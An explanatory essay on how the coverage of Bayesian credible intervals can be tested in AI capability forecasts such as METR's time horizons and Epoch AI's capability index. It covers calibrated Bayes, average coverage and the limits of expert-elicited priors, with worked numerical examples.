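# Testing the coverage of Bayesian credible intervals in AI capability forecasts, and the limits of that test for expert-elicited priors

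## Credible intervals, coverage and the forecasting of AI capability

A forecast of AI capability is an estimate of how well AI systems will perform at some future date, or of when they will reach a given level. Many forecasters also give an interval that they say will contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80, 90 or 95 percent. This probability is the interval's nominal level. Anyone can check it by collecting many intervals from one forecaster or method, waiting for the outcomes, and calculating the share of intervals that contained them, which is called the coverage. If a forecaster issues twenty intervals at a nominal level of 90 percent, about eighteen should contain the outcome.

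Counting how often outcomes fall inside forecasters' intervals is simple, but interpreting the count depends on how the forecasters arrived at those intervals. Many of the intervals rest partly on Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. Assigning 90% probability to a statement does not guarantee that 90% of similar statements will come true.

### Two measures of capability

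Much of the forecasting extrapolates one of two measures. The first is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. It is the human working time of tasks that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

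log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted separately for each AI. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50 percent time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, they put it at about 4 minutes.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can manage, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. Of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant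 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining scores from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method. Results from models that took several of the same benchmarks show which benchmarks are harder, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the hard ones. The scale can therefore track progress over years in which any single benchmark would have become too easy. A score of 160 has no meaning in everyday units, but Epoch AI publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

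### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose an analyst in early 2026 wants to estimate how fast the time horizon doubles. METR's original study, in March 2025, found a doubling about every seven months. The analyst uses this as a tentative starting point, with a best guess of 210 days and a 95 percent probability that the true doubling time is between 105 and 420 days. This probability distribution is the prior, which describes what the analyst believes before using the new data.

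The new data come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a re-estimate with 228 tasks in place of 170. For models since 2023 it gives a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. To use this, the analyst needs the likelihood, which is the probability of getting such data under each possible value of the true doubling time. Data like METR's would be quite probable if the truth were 130 days and very improbable if it were 300. Bayes' rule then multiplies the two together:

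posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The posterior is the probability distribution for the doubling time given the data. The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the product so that the probabilities add up to one.

With a few simplifications the arithmetic is short. Treat METR's range as a 95 percent interval, and let both the prior and the likelihood be bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The centre of the posterior is then an average of the analyst's guess and METR's estimate, in which each counts in proportion to its precision (one divided by its variance). Since the prior is vague, it gets only 8 percent of the weight. The posterior centres on 136 days, and 90 percent of its probability lies between 115 and 160 days. (METR's seven-month trend and its newer estimate share some models. A real analysis would have to avoid counting that evidence twice.)

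### Credible, confidence and prediction intervals

The range from 115 to 160 days is a credible interval, meaning a range that contains the unknown value with a stated posterior probability, given the model and the prior. Many ranges would contain 90 percent of the same posterior, and forecasters commonly choose the one that leaves 5 percent on each side.

METR's own range, from 107 to 161 days, is a confidence interval. Unlike a credible interval, it treats the true value as a fixed number with no probability distribution, and the data as random. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repetitions if its assumptions hold. METR approximates the repetitions by bootstrapping, which means resampling its task families, tasks and runs many times and recomputing the estimate each time. This method uses no prior. Coverage is part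 of the definition of a confidence interval, but a credible interval's coverage has to be checked.

Both are ranges for a parameter, a fixed feature of the trend. A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, such as the measured time horizon of a model that does not exist yet. It has to be wider because the future observation has additional sources of error. METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 136 days, a model on the same trend a year later would reach about 34 hours. Varying the doubling time across the analyst's credible interval gives a range of 26 to 48 hours. The 320-minute estimate is also uncertain, and if its error is treated as independent of the error in the doubling time, the 90 percent range grows to roughly 17 to 68 hours. This range still leaves out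 the scatter of individual models around the trend.

Forecasters do not always say which kind of range they are quoting, but Epoch AI does. It finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and it calculates the interval for that rate by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the data. For the next leading model it gives a separate 90 percent prediction interval, which also accounts for the scatter of models around the trend line. In Epoch AI's table based on data as of 1 September 2026, the prediction interval for 12 November runs from 164.5 to 174.1, a width equal to about eight months of progress.

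Forecasters can compare a prediction interval for the next model's score with the actual score once someone tests the model. They never observe the true doubling time, so they can study the coverage of an interval for it only by simulation or mathematical argument.

### How probability and coverage come apart

Suppose a colleague of the analyst is much surer of the seven-month trend, with the same best guess of 210 days but 95 percent probability on the range from 175 to 252 days. The same METR data shift this colleague's estimate much less than the analyst's, because the colleague's prior has 56 percent of the weight. The resulting 90 percent credible interval is 152 to 191 days. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and each can say that the doubling time lies in their own interval with 90 percent probability, given their own prior.

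To see how often each would be right, imagine METR repeating its measurement many times with fresh tasks and the same precision, while both people recompute their intervals each time and keep their priors. The coverage follows from the bell curves above, for any true doubling time one cares to assume:

| Prior (95 percent range) | 90 percent credible interval from METR's data | Coverage if the truth is 131 days | Coverage if the truth is 210 days |
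| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague: 105 to 420 days | 115 to 160 days | 89 percent | 91 percent |
| Confident: 175 to 252 days | 152 to 191 days | under 0.1 percent | 99 percent |

The vague prior produces intervals that contain the true value about as often as their nominal level states, for any true value between 131 days and seven months. The confident prior's intervals exceed their nominal coverage if the true value is seven months, because the prior adds a good guess to the data. If the true value is 131 days, they miss it almost every time and are narrower than the vague prior's intervals.

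A Bayesian can fairly reply that the confident colleague considered 131 days nearly impossible, so a calculation that assumes it gives little reason to fault the colleague's reasoning. This is correct, because "ninety percent probability" describes what follows from a prior, a model and some data, and the inference can be sound even when the prior is bad. But somebody who has to act on the forecast will usually take the phrase as a claim about the world, that such forecasts are right 90 percent of the time.

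### Expert judgement and the people who rely on it

The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce, and data are very scarce for the most consequential questions about AI. Forecasters then turn to expert elicitation, a set procedure for turning experts' stated judgements into probabilities. A prior built this way is called an elicited prior. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, convenes panels of experts and skilled forecasters to forecast AI progress.

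Other forecasters publish their own judgement without a panel. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecast because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They had to rely mostly on judgement because there is no series of past arrivals from which to calculate the date.

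These forecasts are widely read. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart of time horizons has presumably helped convince people that AI investment will bring returns, and that it helped spur campaigning for a slowdown, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The law firm Trowers notes that the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, gives decision-makers scenarios and forecasts that draw on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

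An interval that is too narrow leads such readers to prepare for too few outcomes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50 percent time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. By early March METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra's guess for December had risen above 100 hours. A 60 percent interval like this one should miss four times in ten, so one miss would prove little about the forecaster. But a safety team that had planned its tests around tasks of 15 to 40 hours would have seen Cotra abandon that range in less than two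 months.

Intervals also come out too narrow when the analysis leaves out a source of error. METR, for example, treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals for individual models by 14 percent and changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

A wide interval helps only the people who look at it. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, yet the newsletter Understanding AI observed that the single point on the chart had contributed a lot to the impression that progress was accelerating. METR staff urged people not to accept the figure without question.

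No regulator or standards body appears to require forecasters of AI capability to report the coverage of their past intervals, so a coverage check is a proposal for how they should report. The closest rule is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier of risk their models have reached so far. They may give a time range or a probability distribution, and they must justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties. The measure requiring these estimates does not require developers to compare earlier ones with what happened.

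The merit of the proposal depends on whether forecasters' intervals have contained the outcome as often as the forecasters claimed, and on whether it is fair to demand this when the prior is expert opinion. Supporters of calibrated Bayes, the view that inference should be Bayesian but that models must also produce intervals with good coverage, make this demand of statistical models. It may be less fair to demand it of an expert who has never seen the event in question and may see it only once.

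## What calibrated Bayes asks of a statistical model

Calibrated Bayes is an attempt to settle a long dispute between Bayesian and frequentist statisticians. Bayesians draw conclusions from a posterior distribution, while frequentists judge a procedure by how it would perform if someone repeated the study many times. Andrew Gelman's *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026) credits Donald Rubin with the observation that Bayesian statistics is a framework for producing inferences and frequentist statistics is a framework for evaluating them, so the same person can do both.

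The main texts on calibrated Bayes differ, however, in what they require of a model. Some require only that the data not look strange under the model, while others require that intervals contain the true value at the stated rate. A model can meet the weaker standard without meeting the stronger one.

### Box on estimation and criticism

George Box, a statistician at the University of Wisconsin, set out one version of calibrated Bayes in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) and restated it in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982). He thought that science needs two kinds of inference. In estimation, the investigator assumes a model and uses only Bayes' rule to work out what the data imply about the unknowns. In criticism, the investigator asks whether the model is believable. Box counted the prior as part of the model, because the prior and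 the assumptions about the data are both guesses that seem worth trying at that stage of the work.

With y for the data and θ for the unknown, the whole model splits into two factors:

p(y, θ) = p(θ | y) × p(y)

The first factor is the posterior. The second is the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of every possible data set, averaged over the prior. Analysts can compute it before the data arrive. If the actual data are among the least probable, some part of the model is suspect, possibly the prior.

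Box's example concerns the success rate in a series of trials. The prior has a mean of 0.2 and carries as much weight as 20 earlier trials, and the investigator then runs 10 new ones. Box calculates the probability, under the model, of an outcome no more likely than the one observed. For 3 successes Box gives 0.42 (the formula actually yields 0.49), so there is no reason to doubt the model. For 8 successes the probability is 0.0013. Bayes' rule still gives a posterior centred on 0.4, although the prior mean was 0.2 and the observed success rate was 0.8. Calculating the posterior would not reveal this conflict to the investigator. The same check on the two priors for METR's doubling time in the previous section gives about 0.2 for the vague prior and 0.0007 for the confident one.

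Some Bayesians prefer to criticize models with Bayes' rule too, by listing several models and computing the probability of each. Box replies that this only ranks the models on the list. Suppose there are three, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If a fourth model that nobody had thought of is a thousand times more probable than those three together, the third model's probability falls from 0.998 to about 0.001. A predictive check might have shown that the third model fitted badly and given a hint of what the fourth should look like.

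Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, held that the posterior is appropriate only after predictive checks have failed to discredit the model. This requires the data to be unsurprising under the model, but does not require the model's intervals to have any particular coverage.

### Rubin's three frequency calculations

Rubin, then as now one of the best-known Bayesian statisticians, objected in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984) to the idea that a Bayesian should put all effort into eliciting one model and let everything else follow from Bayes' rule. An applied statistician, Rubin wrote, should be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice". Rubin's paper describes three calculations that a Bayesian can use for this purpose:

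- Compare stated probabilities with the frequencies of real events. This is the calculation that a forecaster's track record makes possible.
- Work out the operating characteristics of a model's inferences, such as how often its intervals would contain the truth in repeated use, and let the results guide the choice of model.
- Simulate new data from the fitted model and see whether the real data resemble them. Statisticians call this a posterior predictive check.

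The posterior predictive check draws simulated data from the posterior instead of the prior, which Box's check uses. In *Calibrated Bayes* (2006), Roderick Little, a statistician at the University of Michigan, explains that this is an advantage because Box's check is sensitive to the choice of prior even when that choice barely affects the posterior, and has problems when the prior is deliberately uninformative.

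In a small example from Little, seven measurements have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, but the experimenter knows that the true standard deviation is at least 1.5. To check whether a normal model with that constraint is still reasonable, Little simulates data from the fitted model. The simulated variance is at least as low as the observed variance about 6.5 percent of the time, which Little considers low but not exceptional. Critics object that this method uses the same data to fit the model and to test it, so the resulting probabilities do not behave like those of an ordinary significance test. Little accepts this objection but still thinks the method is promising.

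### Little's demand for coverage

Little used these ideas to assign Bayesian methods to inference under a model and frequentist methods to choosing and assessing the model. *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular* (2011) sets the frequentist goal that 95 percent credible intervals should contain the unknown value 95 percent of the time in repeated samples. Little concedes that Bayesian methods do not generally achieve this exactly for complex problems, and *Calibrated Bayes, an Alternative Inferential Paradigm for Official Statistics* (2012) calls for approximately nominal coverage.

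Coverage is a stricter requirement than passing a model check. Little wrote in a *Rejoinder* (2011) that model checks are important but cannot guarantee good predictions of the unknowns.

Suppose a survey agency wants to estimate the mean of some quantity in a population with two strata, groups it can tell apart in advance. Stratum A holds 90 percent of the population and has a mean of 10. Stratum B holds the other 10 percent and has a mean of 50. The standard deviation within each stratum is 10. The true population mean is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14. The agency draws 100 people at random from each stratum so that it can also draw conclusions about the smaller group.

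An analyst who ignores the strata treats the 200 answers as draws from a single bell curve. Half of them come from stratum B, so the sample mean is about 30. The pooled answers have a standard deviation of about 22.4, so the standard error is 22.4/√200 = 1.58 and the 95 percent interval runs from about 26.9 to 33.1.

Little's model gives each stratum its own mean. The posterior for the population mean then weights each stratum by its share of the population, and its variance is

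0.9² × 10²/100 + 0.1² × 10²/100 = 0.82

The square root is 0.91, which gives an interval from about 12.2 to 15.8. Little shows that with a flat prior and known variances, this credible interval is the same as the confidence interval a frequentist would calculate for a stratified sample.

We can compare the two models by holding the population fixed and imagining that the agency draws its two random samples over and over. The analyst who ignores the strata would almost never produce an interval containing 14, while the other analyst would do so 95 percent of the time. This method, called design-based validation, needs no theory of why people differ, because the agency drew the samples at random itself and knows each person's chance of being included.

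A plot of the data would expose the bad model here. But suppose the mean of stratum B is 12 instead of 50, which makes the true population mean 10.2:

| Model | Typical 95 percent interval, B's mean 50 | Coverage | Typical 95 percent interval, B's mean 12 | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the strata | 26.9 to 33.1 | about 0 | 9.6 to 12.4 | 80 percent |
| Separate mean for each stratum | 12.2 to 15.8 | 95 percent | 8.4 to 12.0 | 95 percent |

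An analyst who checks the simpler model by testing for a difference between the two strata means, at the usual 5 percent level, will detect it in only about 29 percent of such surveys. In the other surveys the model passes, but its intervals are no better there and still contain the truth only about 80 percent of the time. Little cites a 1983 simulation study by Hansen, Madow and Tepping that found the same problem in a more realistic setting, where the bias from ignoring strata could be serious even when the diagnostics made the model look plausible.

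Little's remedy is to put the strata into the model from the start, whatever the checks find. Alan Dorfman (2012) found the role of diagnostics in this approach "a little puzzling", since Little could choose such models before seeing any data. His complaint is fair, because the protection in the survey comes mostly from knowing how the agency drew the sample.

### The case from official statistics

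Little argued for calibrated Bayes while he was chief scientist of the US Census Bureau. The bureau used design-based methods for large samples and models for small ones, and Little disliked having to switch philosophies at some arbitrary sample size. Design-based methods also break down in small samples. In the bureau's American Community Survey, the reported margins of error were often larger than the estimates, so some intervals included negative numbers of people.

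A Bayesian model can move gradually from one situation to the other. The bureau's 2004 estimates of child poverty by state combined a direct survey estimate with a prediction from tax returns, food stamp records and the previous census. The direct estimate got 61 percent of the weight in California, which had a sample of 5,834, and 13 percent in Mississippi, which had a sample of 755. Adding the prediction lowered the variance of Mississippi's estimate from 12.0 to 3.9.

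Most of Mississippi's estimate therefore came from records and a regression across all the states, rather than from its own survey data. For surveys, Little recommends relatively weak priors, so that the data outweigh the prior. A forecast of when AI will replace human researchers has no comparable set of cases to draw on, and with a weak prior it would be very uninformative. Little's success with surveys is evidence for calibrated Bayes in problems where the data can largely determine the estimate.

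### Coverage where it matters

Jerzy Neyman, who invented the confidence interval, required at least 95 percent coverage for every possible true value. A Bayesian who cares about coverage can settle for 95 percent on average over the prior. In *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, Rubin (2019) proposed a standard between these two. He argued that, after seeing the data, a statistician should care most about coverage under the true values that could plausibly have produced those data.

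Experts first agree on a list of possible truths. For each one, the statistician simulates many data sets, computes a 95 percent interval from each, and records how often the intervals contain the true value and how often the simulated data closely match the real data. A good method has coverage near 95 percent for the truths that often produce matching data. Poor coverage matters little for a truth that almost never does. Rubin would also mark down a method whose coverage is well above 95 percent for the plausible truths, because a better method could give shorter intervals.

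This weakens the previous section's defence of the confident colleague. On the same bell-curve assumptions, if the true doubling time were 210 days, METR would get an estimate as low as 131 days about three times in a million. Rubin's standard therefore gives little weight to the colleague's excellent coverage at 210 days and a lot to the near-zero coverage at 131 days.

Rubin did not think anyone could do much better than this. Intervals that are accurate in the full Bayesian sense, whatever truth produced the data, are "essentially impossible in practice" unless the model and prior are correct. Conditional calibration has drawbacks too, since people must agree on the list of truths and on what counts as a match before they see the data.

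### What counts as a repetition

Coverage is a share of cases, so anyone who reports it has to say which cases they counted, known as the reference set. The arguments above use three different reference sets.

The survey relies on repetitions of a known random selection, whereas AI companies chose which models to build and when to release them, and the resulting trend happened once. The abstract of *Calibrated Bayes, an inferential paradigm for official statistics* calls the design-based approach "simply not applicable" to data that do not come from a probability sample. Epoch AI imitates repeated sampling by resampling its data, but it has to assume that the data behave like random draws.

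Benchmark tasks are more promising. If an evaluator picked 200 tasks at random from a pool of 5,000, it could give a design-based interval for an AI's success rate on the whole pool. METR's bootstrap follows the same logic, although METR must assume that its tasks resemble a random sample of some wider body of work. Such an interval describes the error in measuring an existing model, not the uncertainty about next year's models.

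Repetitions can also come from a computer simulation, which is always available but can be circular. Gelman points out that Bayesian intervals automatically have the right coverage when the simulation draws the true values from the analyst's own prior and the data from the analyst's own model. A forecaster can use such a simulation to find mistakes in the code, but will learn nothing about the world from it. The simulation becomes informative when the true values come from elsewhere, such as a different prior or a fixed value that a critic finds plausible. The coverage table in the previous section was calculated this way.

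The first of Rubin's calculations uses a forecaster's actual track record. Counting hits and misses requires no model, but applying the count to the next forecast requires an assumption. Rubin described this assumption in a 2025 remark quoted in *Bayesian versus Frequentist*, saying that the frequentist evaluates a procedure over a population of situations and then treats the current situation as a random draw from that population. A commenter on Gelman's post asked what that population would be for the next crewed flight around the Moon, given how much the technology has changed since the Apollo missions. AI forecasters have the same difficulty, because their past intervals mostly concern benchmark scores a few months ahead, and success with those may not carry over to predicting when a new kind of AI will arrive.

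### Subjective and objective Bayesians

Many Bayesians do not accept that their intervals need good coverage. In a 2006 debate on the subject in *Bayesian Analysis*, Michael Goldstein defended subjective Bayes, in which the prior expresses the judgement of a particular person or group, and argued that for many important practical problems no other approach is feasible. To a subjectivist, changing an honest prior to improve coverage means reporting beliefs nobody holds.

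Subjectivists can also object that frequency calculations depend on data that never occurred. Little gives the standard example, in which a coin lands heads 3 times in 12 tosses. If the experimenter planned 12 tosses, the usual one-sided test of a fair coin gives a p-value of 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third head, it gives 0.033. The tosses are the same, and a Bayesian would draw the same conclusion under either plan. Calibrated Bayes avoids part of this objection because it uses Bayes' rule for inference and frequency calculations only to choose and check the model. The checking still depends on hypothetical repetitions.

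James Berger argued for objective Bayes, which reduces the role of personal opinion by using conventional priors that a formal rule selects. Little describes the dispute between subjective and objective Bayesians as a quarrel between siblings that frequentists mostly ignore, though the frequentist Larry Wasserman joined in. In his comment on the two articles, quoted in Jake Metzger's *Objective Bayes is Objective*, Wasserman interprets objective Bayesian inference as "Bayesian methods that have good frequency properties." On this view, a method is objective because of its frequency guarantees, not because a formal rule chose its prior.

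Wasserman called coverage "a weak property" and a minimal requirement. In Little's example of seven measurements, the textbook 95 percent interval for the mean is 1 ± 0.92. If the experimenter knew that the true standard deviation was exactly 1.5, the interval would be 1 ± 1.11, so it should be wider still if the experimenter knows only that the standard deviation is 1.5 or more. Little's Bayesian interval widens to 1 ± 1.45. The textbook interval doesn't use this information and stays at 1 ± 0.92, yet it still has exactly 95 percent coverage.

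Wasserman's position is most useful for people who rely on other people's forecasts, because they have no reason to share the forecaster's prior. But a guarantee of coverage always refers to some set of repetitions, and for a one-off event there may be no set that both sides accept. Goldstein's argument is strongest for such events. Little (2018), in *Calibrated Bayesian Inference*, concedes that no prior is completely objective and asks analysts to state their priors openly so that others can criticise them. Forecasters can do this when they make a forecast, before there are any outcomes with which to check coverage.

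## When a credible interval is right as often as it claims

Once a forecaster has stated a prior, anyone can work out how often the resulting intervals would contain the truth, but the answer depends on where the true values come from. If they come from the prior itself, and the model of the data is right, 95 percent credible intervals contain the truth exactly 95 percent of the time, however little data there is. If there is only one true value, and it is very unlikely under the prior, coverage can be close to zero, as it was for the confident colleague.

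### The average coverage theorem

*Bayesian calibration*, a page of course notes from the University of British Columbia, introduces the theorem through a thought experiment. Many laboratories apply the same Bayesian method to similar problems. For each laboratory, a true value θ is drawn at random, and then data y are drawn from a distribution that depends on θ. The laboratory sees only y, calculates a posterior and reports a credible interval I(y). We then count the laboratories whose interval contains their own θ.

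Suppose that the true values follow the prior π(θ) that the laboratories use, and that the data follow the likelihood p(y | θ) that they assume. Let β be the nominal level of the intervals. Let C(θ) be the coverage at one particular true value, which is the probability that I(y) contains θ when θ is the truth. The theorem is that the average of C(θ) over the prior equals the nominal level:

∫ C(θ) π(θ) dθ = β

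To prove it, note that C(θ) is the total of p(y | θ) over every data set whose interval contains θ. The average coverage is therefore the total of p(y | θ) π(θ) over all pairs of θ and y in which θ lies inside I(y). Bayes' rule lets us write this product the other way round:

p(y | θ) π(θ) = p(θ | y) p(y)

Here p(y) is the predictive distribution that Box used for criticism. We can now add up the pairs one data set at a time. For any given y, the values of θ inside I(y) have a total posterior probability of β, because the laboratory chose the interval to make this so. The average coverage is then

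∫ β p(y) dy = β

since the probabilities of all possible data sets add up to one.

The proof works for any amount of data, any shape of distribution and any rule for choosing the end points. It also works for a prediction interval, with the future observation in place of θ. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) give a full version in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters*, and add that it holds with several unknowns if the average runs over all of them. But the proof assumes that the same joint distribution generates the cases and produces the intervals, which nobody can be sure of outside a simulation.

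### Coverage at a single true value

The theorem guarantees coverage only on average, and coverage can differ greatly from one true value to another. The following numbers are illustrative and not taken from METR.

An analyst's prior for the doubling time of the time horizon is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 7 months and a standard deviation of 1 month. The data give an estimate y with a standard error of 1 month. Prior and data are equally precise, so by the standard formula, which Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) derive in *The Bayesian Way*, the posterior mean is halfway between 7 and y. The posterior variance is 1/2, so the standard deviation is 0.707, and the 95 percent credible interval is

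(7 + y)/2 ± 1.96 × 0.707 = (7 + y)/2 ± 1.386

An estimate of 5 months, for example, gives an interval from 4.6 to 7.4 months.

Now fix the true doubling time at θ and write the estimate as y = θ + e, where the error e is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The centre of the interval misses the truth by (7 + θ + e)/2 − θ, which simplifies to (7 − θ + e)/2. The interval contains θ when this is no larger than 1.386 in either direction, or equivalently when 7 − θ + e lies between −2.772 and 2.772. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, the coverage is

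C(θ) = Φ(2.772 − (7 − θ)) − Φ(−2.772 − (7 − θ))

| True doubling time | Coverage of the 95 percent interval | Prior probability of a truth at least this far from 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 99 percent | 100 percent |
| 6 months | 96 percent | 32 percent |
| 5 months | 78 percent | 5 percent |
| 4 months | 41 percent | 0.3 percent |

Truths above 7 months give the same figures as truths equally far below it. At a truth of 4 months, a perfectly accurate estimate produces an interval from 4.1 to 6.9, which just misses the truth. The interval contains the truth only if the estimate is below about 3.8.

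Average coverage is still exactly 95 percent. If θ varies according to the prior, 7 − θ and e are independent normal variables, each with a variance of 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1.414, so it falls within 2.772 (1.96 standard deviations) of zero 95 percent of the time. The prior gives a 74 percent probability that θ is within 1.13 months of the prior mean. Coverage exceeds 95 percent in that range, which makes up for the poor coverage further out.

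Ignoring the prior would give the confidence interval y ± 1.96, which has 95 percent coverage whatever the true value is. That interval is 3.9 months wide, while the credible interval is 2.8 months wide. The analyst gets the narrower interval by accepting a risk of poor coverage if the true value is far from 7 months. That risk is plausible, since METR's estimate of 131 days is about 4.3 months.

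Average coverage can also mislead because it depends on where the prior puts its weight. Heinrich and colleagues consider a physicist who counts rare events and uses a flat prior to set a 90 percent upper limit on their rate. With no events the limit is 2.3, so any true rate below 2.3 is always within the limit and coverage there is 100 percent. Coverage never falls below 90 percent, yet the average is 90 percent because a flat prior gives nearly all its weight to enormous rates that don't matter to physicists. They therefore consider the average of "academic rather than practical interest", especially with a flat prior. They also warn that in other problems a 95 percent credible interval can have zero coverage at some true values.

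### When the true values do not follow the prior

A forecaster typically works on many problems whose true values vary in some unknown way. This case falls between one fixed truth and truths that follow the prior exactly, and is more realistic than either. Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, call the actual distribution of these true values the parameter-generating distribution. They call the share of intervals that contain the true value over a long series of different studies "labwise coverage". Labwise coverage equals the nominal level if the prior and the parameter-generating distribution are the same.

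The doubling-time example shows what happens if they differ. Suppose the analyst keeps using the same prior on many technologies, each with its own true doubling time, and these true values are normally distributed:

| Actual distribution of doubling times | Coverage over many technologies |
| --- | --- |
| Mean 7 months, standard deviation 0.5 | 99 percent |
| Mean 7 months, standard deviation 1 (same as the prior) | 95 percent |
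| Mean 7 months, standard deviation 2 | 78 percent |
| Mean 5 months, standard deviation 1 | 71 percent |

Gustafson and Greenland ran a larger version of this test with an example from epidemiology, where most suspected causes of disease have almost no effect and a few have large ones. They simulated 500,000 studies and compared 95 percent intervals from several priors:

| Interval | Coverage | Average length |
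| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence interval, no prior | 95.0 percent | 0.62 |
| Prior equal to the parameter-generating distribution | 95.0 percent | 0.33 |
| Normal prior with twice the actual variance | 96.5 percent | 0.51 |
| Normal prior with half the actual variance | 92.1 percent | 0.36 |
| Prior that makes large effects too rare and too small | 89.8 percent | 0.24 |

A prior that was too wide made the intervals longer but kept coverage above 95 percent. Priors that were too narrow made the intervals shorter and reduced coverage. These losses were modest, as Gustafson and Greenland say, but every prior in the simulation was centred in the right place. In the last row of the doubling-time table, the prior has the right width but is centred in the wrong place, and the loss of coverage is severe.

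They cite two other statisticians, Bayarri and Berger, who drew on Neyman to stress that coverage over a series of different problems matters in practice. If all misses are equally serious, a laboratory whose 95 percent intervals are right in 95 percent of its studies has little to gain from coverage at each fixed true value. This argument suits a forecaster who answers hundreds of questions of similar importance. It is less convincing for a government that needs to know one doubling time, because good intervals for other quantities will not make up for a bad one here.

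Forecasters can also improve the prior with experience by using a hierarchical model, which treats the prior's centre as unknown and estimates it from earlier cases. In an example from Gustafson and Greenland, the prior is badly placed and the 95 percent intervals initially have less than 80 percent coverage, but coverage approaches 95 percent as earlier studies accumulate. The method assumes that the earlier cases and the new one are draws from the same distribution. Gustafson and Greenland note that this is doubtful when all the studies concern the same relationship at different dates, unless the model allows for a trend. This concern clearly applies to successive estimates of how fast AI is improving.

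### When the data outweigh the prior

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the prior stops mattering as the number of observations n grows. Under those conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on an efficient estimate of θ, such as the maximum likelihood estimate (the value that makes the data most probable). The posterior variance approaches 1/(n I(θ)), where I(θ) is the Fisher information, a measure of how well one observation distinguishes θ from nearby values. In repeated samples, the estimate scatters around the true value with the same variance, so the coverage of a 95 percent credible interval approaches 95 percent at each fixed true value, like that of a 95 percent confidence interval.

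The version in Bochkina's *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) requires the following:

- The model is right, so some value of θ describes how the data actually arise.
- The number of parameters is fixed, and the truth does not lie on the edge of the range of possible values.
- The likelihood varies smoothly with θ, and the data carry information about every parameter.
- The prior density is continuous near the truth. It must also be above zero there, since no amount of data can revive a value that the prior has ruled out.

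The convergence can be slow. In the doubling-time example with a true value of 4 months, coverage starts at 41 percent. Four times as much independent data halves the standard error and raises coverage to 76 percent. Sixteen times as much data gives about 90 percent, and a hundred times as much gives 94 percent.

Forecasters of AI capability cannot collect data at that rate. A time-horizon trend gains one point for each new leading model, and running old models on more tasks makes the existing points more accurate but adds no dates. The points are also not independent, because METR tests different models on the same tasks.

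More data also doesn't help estimate a parameter that the data carry no information about. In another of Gustafson and Greenland's examples, a survey samples 500 people and some do not answer. The answers contain no information about how the people who didn't answer differ from the rest, so the posterior for that difference is the same as the prior. If the prior matches how such differences actually vary from survey to survey, 95 percent intervals for the population have 95 percent coverage. If the actual differences range 1.5 times as far in each direction as the prior allows, coverage falls to 80 percent. An analyst who assumes there is no difference gets 42 percent coverage, even when the prior would have given 95 percent.

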